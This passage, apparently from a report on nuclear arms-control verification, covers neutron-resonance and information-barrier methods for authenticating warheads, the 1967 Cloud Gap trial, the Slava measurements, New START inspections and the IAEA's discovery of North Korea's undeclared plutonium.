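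Real warheads would take much longer, because they are thicker and the lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker. The researchers estimate that their equipment would have to run for more than a year to test the hardest design they considered, plutonium inside depleted uranium. A dedicated facility with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors could test that design in about five hours per angle. It would need 15 to 20 minutes if the weapon used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. The researchers estimate that such a facility would cost about $5 million.

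Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's spectrum and not just a verdict. Each of uranium-238's several lines gives him another equation linking the thickness of the warhead to that of the foil. With enough lines and some approximations, he might be able to work out both thicknesses. The host can prevent this by placing plates of warhead material, of undisclosed thickness, in front of the warhead. The inspector could then work out only the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates. The researchers left these plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong, so they did not test this protection. They also say the smooth background between the lines still needs a thorough check for leaked information.

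### A mask for slow neutrons

Neutron resonance transmission uses neutrons with energies of roughly 1 to 200 electronvolts, instead of the 14 million used for radiographs. The source emits them in short pulses, and a detector beyond the object records when they arrive. A neutron that covers a distance d in time t has energy

E = m(d/t)²/2

where m is its mass. Over 15 meters, a neutron with 50 electronvolts takes about 150 microseconds and one with 1 electronvolt takes about 1,060. If unusually few neutrons arrive at the time corresponding to a plutonium-239 resonance, there is plutonium-239 in the way.

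Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated this test on a pit, the hollow ball of plutonium at the center of a warhead. The host hides the pit's shape with a mask, a second piece of plutonium shaped so that every neutron crosses the same total thickness of pit and mask, 5 centimeters in the simulation. The image then looks like that of a flat plate. The mask is a negative of the pit, much like the preload in the bubble-detector protocol.

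To hide the composition as well, the host adds a flat slab with an undisclosed thickness and mix of isotopes. In the simulations, the slab was 2 centimeters thick, and the inspector could not tell these three combinations apart:

- a pit and mask with 93 percent plutonium-239, and a slab with 41 percent
- a pit, mask and slab that all had 78 percent
- a pit and mask with 70 percent, and a slab of "super-grade" plutonium, which has about 98 percent

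The spectra match because the beam crosses almost the same amount of plutonium-239 each time. In centimeters, the totals are 5 × 0.93 + 2 × 0.41 = 5.47, 7 × 0.78 = 5.46 and 5 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.98 = 5.46.

About 100,000 neutrons were enough to detect a reactor-grade pit at five standard deviations. Hecla and Danagoulian estimate that a research reactor could supply that many in a fraction of a second, and a compact source in about 12 seconds.

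The method is called a zero-knowledge proof, but it does not meet the strict definition. An inspector who knew only that two pits matched could not simulate the spectrum, because it depends on how much of each isotope the beam crossed. In the example, the inspector learns that the pit contains between 70 and 93 percent plutonium-239, and he may also learn an upper limit on its mass. The host can make these limits too loose to be useful. For example, learning that a pit weighs less than 10 kilograms is of little use to an inspector if the critical mass is about 6. But the host has to decide which limits are harmless, and this becomes harder if the inspector can combine several measurements.

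Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a simpler version with real neutrons and did not claim it was zero-knowledge. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten for plutonium-240. The genuine object was a cylinder 3 centimeters long, nine-tenths molybdenum and one-tenth tungsten. A single detector recorded one spectrum for the whole object in about five minutes, without forming an image. Plates of the same two metals formed the host's secret filter.

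They scored the difference between two spectra much as Philippe and colleagues had scored patterns of metal cubes, but used energy intervals instead of detectors. Identical objects should score about 1,200, roughly the number of intervals. Genuine objects scored between 1,124 and 1,234. A cylinder that was half tungsten scored 5,491, and one that was nine-tenths tungsten scored 10,957.

They also tested a box with the same thickness of each metal along the beam as the genuine cylinder. It passed head-on with a score of 1,196, but failed when they turned it by 45 degrees (1,532) and 90 degrees (1,823). The host changes the filter for each angle, because an inspector who saw several angles through the same filter could compare them and learn about the object's shape. Turning the object would not distinguish two hollow balls with walls of equal thickness but different radii if the beam always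 passed through the center, so the inspector would also have to vary where the beam hits.

Slow neutrons penetrate the explosive around a pit poorly. The thickness estimated for one Soviet design would weaken the beam about a thousandfold, so Engel and Danagoulian assume that the host has already removed the pit. This adds little work under a disarmament treaty, since the host has to dismantle the warhead anyway. But a state declaring warheads for a simulated war wants to keep them in service. It could agree to dismantle a small random sample, or use the X-ray method, which works on complete warheads but takes longer.

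### Where the template comes from

Like the bubble-detector test, both of these tests need a template that the inspector trusts for other reasons. Even a plutonium line in the spectrum does not show that the item contains plutonium, because the host's foil or mask contains it too. Hecla and Danagoulian describe one way to get a template:

1. Inspectors arrive at a missile base without warning and choose a warhead at random from one of the missiles.
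2. The inspectors and the host take it to the test site together, keeping it in their joint custody.
3. The host dismantles the template and a candidate warhead in a closed area. The inspectors cannot watch, but nothing can enter or leave. She puts each pit in a marked box and the other parts in unmarked boxes.
4. The inspectors check the unmarked boxes with a Geiger counter. If these contain nothing radioactive, the pits must be in the marked boxes.
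5. The two sides compare the marked boxes using the neutron beam.

Step 4 would need a different check for a warhead that has uranium outside its pit, as many designs do.

The argument for trusting the template is that a country relying on its missiles to deter an attack will put real warheads on them. Comparing several warheads from different missiles with one another strengthens the argument. If 10 percent of the deployed warheads were dummies, one chosen at random would be a dummy one time in ten, but three chosen at random would all be dummies only about one time in a thousand.

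This argument is weaker for a simulated war. A state that wants to look stronger than it is may put dummies on its missiles, and the less it expects to fight a real war, the less it risks by doing so. If every deployed warhead is a dummy, the template will be one too, however many warheads the inspectors choose. Deployed missiles also provide templates only for the designs they carry, so warheads of other types in storage would need templates from elsewhere. Vavrek and colleagues consider it an open question how to establish that a template is authentic, and expect the answer to require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

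The two sides could also test the template's attributes directly, for example by measuring the mass of its plutonium. This would reveal secrets unless the instrument hid the measurements from the inspector.

### Chips that nobody can fully inspect

An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The host must be sure the device does not leak the rest of the measurement, and the inspector must be sure it has no hidden switch that would let a dummy pass. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) conclude that no device had satisfied both sides after thirty years of research. Most prototypes used complex electronics, and one ran a version of Windows XP. Modern chips have millions or billions of transistors that are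 too small to see with ordinary X-ray imaging, so neither side can rule out a hidden function.

Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. The chip's designers in the 1970s are also very unlikely to have built in a way to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later. The limited processing power makes it harder to hide extra functions in the software, which takes up about 4,000 bytes.

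The computer counts gamma rays from an object, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those in a template. Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the genuine item and cobalt plus a weak cesium source as the spoof. They measured each item 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the two items' scores did not overlap. The test shows that an old computer can do the calculations, but not that it would detect a well-made dummy warhead.

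The inspectors would also have to confirm that the chip was an unaltered 6502. Kütt and Glaser plan to examine whether high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or proof of a chip's age, could establish this. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that an adversary can alter hardware below the transistor level, so a correct layout might not be enough. They propose a sensor with no electronics instead.

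Other proposals use more complex software. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes running a neural network on encrypted measurements. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 scheme from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol. A neural network might detect differences that a simple statistical test would miss. But both sides would have to trust its training as well as the computer that ran it, and a host might be able to design a dummy that passed the test.

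### A circuit with about 500 parts

Kowitt and colleagues built an instrument with no software or programmable parts. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, which inspectors can X-ray, cut open or test individually.

The circuit carries out a reduced version of the slow-neutron test. After each pulse of neutrons, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage works as a clock. A gate lets the detector's signal through only while the voltage is between two agreed levels. The rest of the time, the circuit diverts the signal to ground. Another stage filters out most of the gamma rays, and a row of lights shows the neutron count in binary. The full signal, which might reveal secrets, reaches only 15 of the components.

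Kowitt and colleagues tested the circuit at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The genuine item was a 0.7-millimeter foil of uranium containing 91.7 percent uranium-235, and the spoof was a 2-millimeter plate of depleted uranium. Thin strips of uranium with 19.8 percent uranium-235 represented the host's mask.

They counted neutrons that arrived between 54 and 58 microseconds, around a uranium-235 resonance, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither isotope has a resonance. They divided the first count rate by the second. The ratio falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. A material that absorbs neutrons at all energies would lower both rates, so a host could not use such a material to imitate uranium-235.

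The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium. The uncertainty on the difference is √(0.008² + 0.016²), or about 0.018, so the two ratios are about six standard deviations apart. The longest run took nearly two hours.

This result leaves out three runs from a day when the neutron source was unstable and count rates for the same setup varied by more than 15 percent. The circuit measures one time window and then the other, so a change in the source between the two distorts the ratio. On the excluded day, the ratios were 0.388 and 0.390 for the enriched uranium and 0.453 for the depleted uranium, about three standard deviations apart. Including these runs would not have changed the conclusion, because all seven runs together give a difference of more than six standard deviations if counting errors are the only source of uncertainty.

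The instability suggests a way to cheat. If a host secretly raised the source's output by about 30 percent while the circuit measured the second window, depleted uranium would give the same ratio as enriched uranium. Measuring both windows at once would prevent this, and Kowitt and colleagues propose it for later versions.

The test was also easy, because the two kinds of uranium were near opposite extremes of enrichment. With the same uncertainties, a spoof with a ratio halfway between the two would differ from the genuine item by only three standard deviations, and the measurement would have to run four times as long to reach six. Kowitt and colleagues did not test plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or spoofs that had the right materials in the wrong arrangement. They also did not work out how to check the rest of the equipment, including the detector, its power supply and the connection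 to the neutron source.

### Destroying all but two copies

The most thorough way to inspect a device is to take it apart, but then nobody can use it. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspectors supply n copies of the equipment. The host chooses n − 2 of them to take apart, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspectors have tampered with two copies, the host misses both only if it happens to leave that pair intact. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the probability is 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies.

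Kowitt and colleagues use the same formula as a limit on the probability of "an undetected malicious substitution". This understates the risk if one tampered copy is enough. A single device that secretly recorded the full spectrum could reveal information about a warhead the first time the host used it. The inspectors would then do better to tamper with only one copy, which survives with probability 2/n.

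| Copies supplied | Chance that two tampered copies both survive | Chance that a single tampered copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 | 2.2 percent | 20 percent |
| 20 | 0.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 | 0.08 percent | 4 percent |
| 200 | 0.005 percent | 1 percent |

If the two sides made only one measurement and chose between the surviving copies at random, the risk from a single tampered copy would fall by half, to 1/n. Over many measurements, they would almost certainly use both copies.

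These figures assume that the host recognizes tampering in any copy she takes apart. If she missed it 10 percent of the time, a single tampered copy among ten would go undetected 28 percent of the time instead of 20. If she could never recognize it, extra copies would not help. The check therefore suits simple equipment best. Two hundred copies of the analog circuit would contain about 100,000 parts, most of them cheap and easy to test, but 200 neutron sources and detectors would cost far more.

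The inspectors also need to know that the host did not alter the two surviving copies, so they would want to examine both after the inspection. A host might refuse if the equipment still held secret measurements. A host could more easily agree with the analog circuit, because it stores only a count that the inspectors have already seen.

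## Exercises with real and mock warheads

Tests on metal cubes and uranium foils leave out much of a real inspection. Warheads contain explosives, the buildings around them hold other secrets, and someone has to track each item as it moves between rooms. Governments and scientists have run trials under these conditions since the 1960s. The earliest trial is the most useful for judging claims of strength, because its organizers mixed dozens of fakes with real weapons and recorded how many of the fakes inspectors caught.

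### Forty weapons and 32 fakes

In the 1960s, the United States offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Inspectors would verify that each side obtained the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Defense Department and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had set up a joint project in 1963 to test such measures. ACDA's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results of the project's Field Test 34, which took place in 1967 at four plants that made and retired American weapons.

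The 26 inspectors were nearly all serving military officers, and they had ten days of training. They examined four identical batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes. There were four kinds of fake:

- a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose
- an artillery shell containing a little uranium
- a bomb with steel in place of its second stage
- a training warhead from a Hawk missile, rebuilt to resemble an advanced fission weapon

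The organizers expected the inspectors to detect the first three as they gained access to better instruments, and expected the Hawk to pass every test. In the table, each level of access includes the ones above it.

| What inspectors could examine or use | Fakes caught | Real weapons accepted | Classified facts exposed during the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon, with its doors taped over | 3 percent | 85 percent | 34 |
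| Open doors and a Geiger counter | 40 percent | 90 percent | 41 |
| Cameras, neutron counters and gamma-ray spectrometers | 53 percent | 92 percent | 60 |
| X-ray images | 62 percent | 95 percent | 112 |

At the lowest level, an item the inspectors accepted was no more likely to be real than one picked at random. At these rates, they would accept 8.5 of the ten real weapons in a batch and 7.8 of the eight fakes, so 52 percent of the accepted items would be real, compared with 56 percent of the whole batch. With X-rays, about 76 percent of the accepted items would be real. So many fakes passed partly because the rules required inspectors to call an item real unless they could give a reason to doubt it.

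Inspectors with more expertise might not have done much better. After the test, five teams from the weapons laboratories judged the same items on paper, using the information available at each level. They caught 58 percent of the fakes at the X-ray level, slightly fewer than the officers had. With the information they would have had from watching the complete disassembly, they identified every item correctly. Even then, some were only 99 percent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force, because small errors in a weapon's dimensions can weaken the explosion.

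The 62 percent figure is also an average over four designs, three of which the organizers intended the inspectors to catch. A state that wanted to exaggerate its arsenal would make many copies of whichever fake was most likely to pass.

### What the host gave away

The inspectors who saw only the outside of the weapons still had access to 34 classified facts, mostly through tours of the plants. Empty shipping containers revealed the size of some plutonium pits. They also showed that some weapons used gas boosting, in which a small amount of fusion fuel increases the force of the explosion. The length of an antenna revealed the frequency of a radar fuze. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed another classified fact.

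The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that a special building could prevent most of these leaks. The host would use tools that fit every weapon, cover antennas, blend uranium of different enrichments, and melt or crush other parts before inspectors saw them. This is an early version of managed access, in which agreed rules let the host hide or remove what inspectors do not need to see. These measures would reduce the number of facts exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one. But inspectors at that level could detect almost no fakes, and inspectors with X-rays would still learn 59 facts.

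Weapons experts also scored how valuable the information would be to a foreign country. Their average scores were 8.6 for the outside of the weapons, 97.2 for everything up to the X-rays, and 445.2 for complete access to disassembly, though a few very high scores raised the last average. Complete access was the only level at which anyone identified every item, so gaining confidence meant giving up secrecy. Methods developed decades later address this problem by comparing warheads without revealing their design.

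### Safety rules, scales and careless remarks

The inspectors also had to check samples of the recovered uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the host controlled. The host's staff cheated in 187 steps of this work by switching materials or adjusting instruments, and the inspectors caught seven of these attempts. They caught three because a rigged instrument malfunctioned and showed less iron in the samples than the inspectors could see. They caught another because a technician mentioned in front of them that someone had changed a part overnight. Three professional scientists later repeated the analysis and caught none of 12 attempts.

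Safety rules made cheating easier. The limit on plutonium in a worker's body was 0.6 micrograms, about the weight of a dust particle, so inspectors were not allowed to handle the plutonium. They had to watch technicians work inside sealed glove boxes, and those same technicians were switching the materials. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers took the weapons apart, inspectors could not use flashbulbs because of the high explosives, so their photographs were poor.

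The inspectors did not see the weapons being taken apart. To check that nothing had disappeared, they compared the weight of each batch with the weight of everything that came out of the four plants. Unreliable scales, smelting losses and arithmetic mistakes left discrepancies of up to 800 pounds. That was only 3 percent of a batch's weight, but about 93 percent of the weight of the fissile material recovered from a batch. The inspectors therefore could not have told from the weights whether the host had kept most of that material.

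Examining each weapon took about 25 minutes. Planning, running and analyzing the test took 43 person-years, or about seven person-months for each of the 72 items. Routine inspections would take less work, since much of this effort went into organizing an experiment. Staff at the agency that owned the plants had doubted that the test would be of much value, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967). But the test revealed problems, few of which would have shown up in a laboratory.

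### Twenty-four minutes on a Soviet cruiser

In July 1989, the Soviet Navy let American scientists take measurements on an operational warhead. The cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launch tubes. A team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, placed a gamma-ray detector on the tube, about 70 centimeters from the warhead. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. The team collected 24 minutes of data by adding periods for setup and calibration.

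The detector clearly identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, calculated that it could have identified them from about 4 meters away. The Soviet neutron detector had a longer range because it was much larger and because neutrons travel through shielding differently. Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report that a helicopter carrying it detected the warhead from up to 76 meters away. Another Soviet detector, on a vessel alongside, picked up radioactivity from the cruiser's steel but not from the warhead.

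Both governments had reasons to avoid such measurements. The US Navy refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships and would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, because foreign ports might object. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory strenuously opposed the experiment. Von Hippel told Cochran that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had overruled the laboratory head.

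Experts disagree about how much the experiment revealed. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead from the data and found that many designs fitted. The plutonium could have weighed 3 to 6 kilograms, for example, and the explosive around it could have been 3 to 10 centimeters thick. They concluded that measurements at a few places, lasting less than an hour, would not reveal sensitive details. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. According to Cochran, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, searched a library of American designs for the one that best matched the data. He heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon fueled by highly enriched uranium, though he thought this did not harm Soviet security. The same measurement can therefore reveal much more to a rival that already builds warheads.

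Enough tungsten around the warhead would have hidden it, which is a serious weakness if a treaty bans nuclear missiles at sea. A state that wants to prove it has nuclear missiles has no reason to shield them, so the method is better suited to confirming that they are present. But a dummy containing the right uranium and plutonium might pass as real, and several of the dummies in the 1967 test did contain nuclear material.

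### Giving an outside agency the job

The United States and Russia later considered having the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check material from their weapons. *The Trilateral Initiative* (Shea) describes a joint effort from 1996 to 2002 to design a system for this. The IAEA ordinarily inspects peaceful nuclear material, but some of the weapons material was still in classified forms. The task depends on whether the host has processed the material so that none of its properties could reveal weapon secrets (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*).

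The three parties made substantial progress on plans for particular sites in both countries. New governments then took office in Washington and Moscow, and by Shea's account they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the parties' model agreement could still be the basis for IAEA inspections. But the agreement was meant for material that states had permanently given up, and a state declaring warheads for a simulated war would be less willing to place them under another organization's seals for good.

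### Norway plays the nuclear power

Britain and Norway were the first nuclear-armed and non-nuclear countries to work together on verifying warhead dismantlement (Hoibraten, 2011). The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so a Norwegian inspector must not learn how to build a warhead. The two countries therefore needed managed access and an information barrier.

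Norway and Britain swapped roles in the exercises. Norway built a mock dismantlement facility and acted as the nuclear-armed host, while Britain sent the inspectors. According to the UK government, the inspectors visited the facility in December 2008 and negotiated what they could check. They returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so mistakes in managed access could not expose a real Norwegian design. This made the exercise safe, but it also removed a real host's main reason for obstructing inspectors.

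On that second visit, the teams carried out the first field test of two information barriers they had designed together, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). Joint design means that neither side has to accept a machine whose workings only the other understands. But both sides still have to confirm that the machine being used matches the design.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the barrier determines whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. Fetter and colleagues estimated that the plutonium on the *Slava* was about 96 percent plutonium-239 and 4 percent plutonium-240, a ratio of 24 to 1. If the threshold were 10 to 1, this plutonium would pass, and the inspector would learn only that the ratio was higher than 10 to 1. The barrier would also pass a practice bomb with a ball of weapons-grade plutonium in its nose.

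Britain and Norway later worked with Sweden and the United States in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which held an exercise called LETTERPRESS in 2017. A participant's account published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, says Norway shared lessons from both collaborations with the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). NTI and the US State Department lead this group of 25 countries. NTI reports that IPNDV members also took part in the NuDiVe exercises, which brought technical and policy experts together in 2019 and 2022.

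IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants in one of the partnership's walkthroughs concluded that existing technologies and procedures offer a path to dismantling warheads under international monitoring, although "tough challenges remain". Their judgment is useful evidence that people from many countries can agree on a procedure, but it does not show how often the procedure would catch fakes, which the 1967 test did measure for its own methods.

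### Fakes that the inspector brings

Measuring such a rate requires including items that should fail. According to Marleau and colleagues, the Sandia panel that reviewed the zero-knowledge proposal in September 2014 suggested letting inspectors include such items during real inspections, so that they would see the equipment reject something. But a failed test in the preload method leaks secrets, and the panel did not find a way to show, without risking a leak, that the equipment could detect a fake.

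The panel also thought that the inspector's last-minute choices would reduce the need to authenticate every piece of equipment. It asked whether a test could compare a warhead with the template as it was when both sides first accepted it, without anyone bringing the template to every inspection, but left the question open.

Even an exercise that includes fakes may be weak evidence of how inspectors would perform against a host determined to cheat. If inspectors catch all eight fakes in an exercise, the true chance of missing one could still be as high as 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They would have to catch 59 in a row to bring that limit below 5 percent, and the result would apply only to the kinds of fake they had seen. A real host could spend years rehearsing and would use its best method every time. Inspectors missed 96 percent of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament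 Agency's laboratory tricks, which the agency acknowledged were unsophisticated compared with what was possible.

An inspector in an exercise can call a real weapon fake without starting a crisis, whereas a false accusation in a real inspection could wreck a settlement. The 1967 inspectors wrongly rejected 5 percent of real weapons when they used X-rays. At that rate, an honest state that presented 100 warheads would face about five false accusations. Real inspectors might therefore hesitate to report their suspicions, which would help a cheating host.

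Exercises also test only the items that the host presents. On the *Slava*, the scientists had to take the Soviet Navy's word that there were no other nuclear weapons on board.

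## What treaty inspections have counted and missed

Arms-control treaties must cover whole forces, not only the items a host brings to an exercise. The most detailed recent example is New START, a US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Strategic weapons are those with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers.

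### How New START tied a list to missiles

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, the two countries had 45 days to declare their deployed warheads and all their missiles and other delivery systems. They then updated the data every six months. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that the database gave the location, number and technical characteristics of the weapons. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a serial number that appeared both in the database and on the weapon.

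Between updates, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. If a missile went from a factory to a storage depot and then to a silo, the notifications gave its identifier at each step. An inspector who later visited the base could read the identifier to check that the right missile was there. The host could not easily count one missile at two bases, because the same identifier would appear twice.

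An inspection of a missile base went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors gave little more than a day's notice that they were coming, and named the base only after they had landed.
2. The host stopped moving treaty weapons at that base.
3. When the inspectors arrived, the host told them which missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried.
4. The inspectors chose a missile.
5. The host opened the front of the missile, with covers over the warheads to hide their shape, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

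This count improved on that of the 1991 START treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START assigned a number of warheads to each launcher, which gave an upper limit but not necessarily the actual number. A missile assigned ten warheads counted as ten even if it carried four. New START counted the warheads on each missile, though it treated every bomber as carrying one.

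The inspectors counted objects but did not confirm that they were real warheads. They were allowed to use radiation detectors to check a host's claim that an object was non-nuclear, but not to check that a covered warhead was nuclear. The treaty did not need to allow the second check, because a host that put dummies on its missiles would only use up its own quota.

In 2011, the United States and Russia each carried out all 18 inspections that New START allowed per year. By the spring of 2012, they had exchanged over 2,300 notifications, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2023, the department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications, or nearly six notifications a day.

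By then the system was already failing. The United States and Russia had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in the treaty. Inside Defense reported that Russia did not provide the data due in March, although it had not formally withdrawn. In June, the United States stopped notifying Russia about its own missiles and sharing the data they transmit during test flights. *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes* reports that the US reasons included Russia's refusal to host inspections. Each side then had an aging list of the other's weapons and less and less evidence of where those weapons were.

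New START expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In October, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* wrote that there were no treaties limiting the U.S. and Russian arsenals, no unofficial understandings and no talks on new agreements. Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits temporarily, but the United States wanted any new agreement to include China.

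The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins arms-control talks.

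New START covered only part of each arsenal. It tracked missiles and bombers, and inspectors counted warheads only on the missiles they chose to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues point out that the treaty neither limited nor counted warheads in storage, short-range weapons or warheads awaiting dismantlement. The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 short-range warheads. The warhead passport that Perry and Zhukov designed would track these as well.

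### The odds of finding a false entry

Suppose a party declares N items, F of them false, and inspectors examine n at random. The first item they choose is genuine with probability (N − F)/N. If it is, N − F − 1 genuine items remain among N − 1, so the next is genuine with probability (N − F − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the n fractions gives the probability that the inspectors see no false item:

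P(miss) = C(N − F, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a party declares 120 missiles, 20 of them false, and the inspectors examine 18, the product is

100/120 × 99/119 × … × 83/103 ≈ 0.028

The inspectors therefore have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false entry if they recognize every fake they examine. Their chances are much lower when only a few entries are false.

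| False entries among 120 | Chance that 18 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent |
| 2 | 28 percent |
| 5 | 56 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent |

The inspectors would have to examine 114 of the 120 items to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false entry. But small exaggerations also gain less. Suppose the party gets credit for its false entries only if the inspectors find none of them, and faces no penalty if caught. Inventing 20 missiles gains it only 20 × 0.028, or about 0.6 of a missile on average. Its best choice is to invent six, which would go undetected 37 percent of the time and gain it about 2.2 missiles on average. A penalty for being caught would reduce the average gain further.

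New START's inspectors would have had lower odds of finding a false entry than the table shows. Only ten of the 18 annual inspections could go to bases with deployed weapons, and ten inspections would have an 85 percent chance of finding at least one of 20 false entries. Inspectors also miss fakes. At the detection rates in the 1967 American exercise, the 97 percent chance for 18 inspections falls to about 87 percent if the inspectors have X-ray images and 9 percent if they see only the outside of the weapon. New START's inspectors counted covered objects, which is much closer to seeing only the outside.

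Repeated inspections can make up for a low chance of detection in any one year. If one entry stays false for ten years and the inspectors draw a new random sample of 18 every year, their chance of finding it rises from 15 percent in the first year to 80 percent over all ten. Parties to a simulated war may have only one round of inspections before the simulator produces its result.

A sample of any size tests only what is on the list. Inspectors might notice an extra missile at a base they visit, but for undeclared sites they depend on satellites, spies and traces that hidden activity leaves elsewhere. Three countries' nuclear programs show how much such evidence can establish.

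### North Korea's missing plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. Its officials said the plutonium had come from a few damaged fuel rods processed in a single run in the spring of 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the IAEA discovered within months that this account could not be complete.

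Inspectors took samples of nuclear waste and wiped the insides of the glove boxes where workers handled newly purified plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the purification took place. After t years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is approximately

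e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2/14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. A single run would have left residue of a single age, but the agency's samples pointed to runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

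The isotopes did not match either. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel rods should contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea presented, so the plant had apparently processed other rods. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more radiation in the reactor than North Korea claimed.

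North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how radiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box measurements.

The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not by how much. The extra plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Using intelligence reports, Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

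Two other kinds of evidence could have narrowed the range. One was waste that North Korea appeared to have hidden. Satellite photographs showed a two-story building near the plutonium plant, and later ones showed earth piled against its lower floor. Inspectors who visited in September 1992, before they learned of the photographs, saw what looked like a one-story building. They had no equipment for finding a hidden basement. When they asked to return and take samples from below the floor, North Korea refused.

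In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea. Special inspections are supposed to give the agency access beyond routine visits. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though it later suspended its withdrawal. Kelley (2023), who took part in the IAEA's weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in practice lost the right to demand special inspections because it has hardly ever used it.

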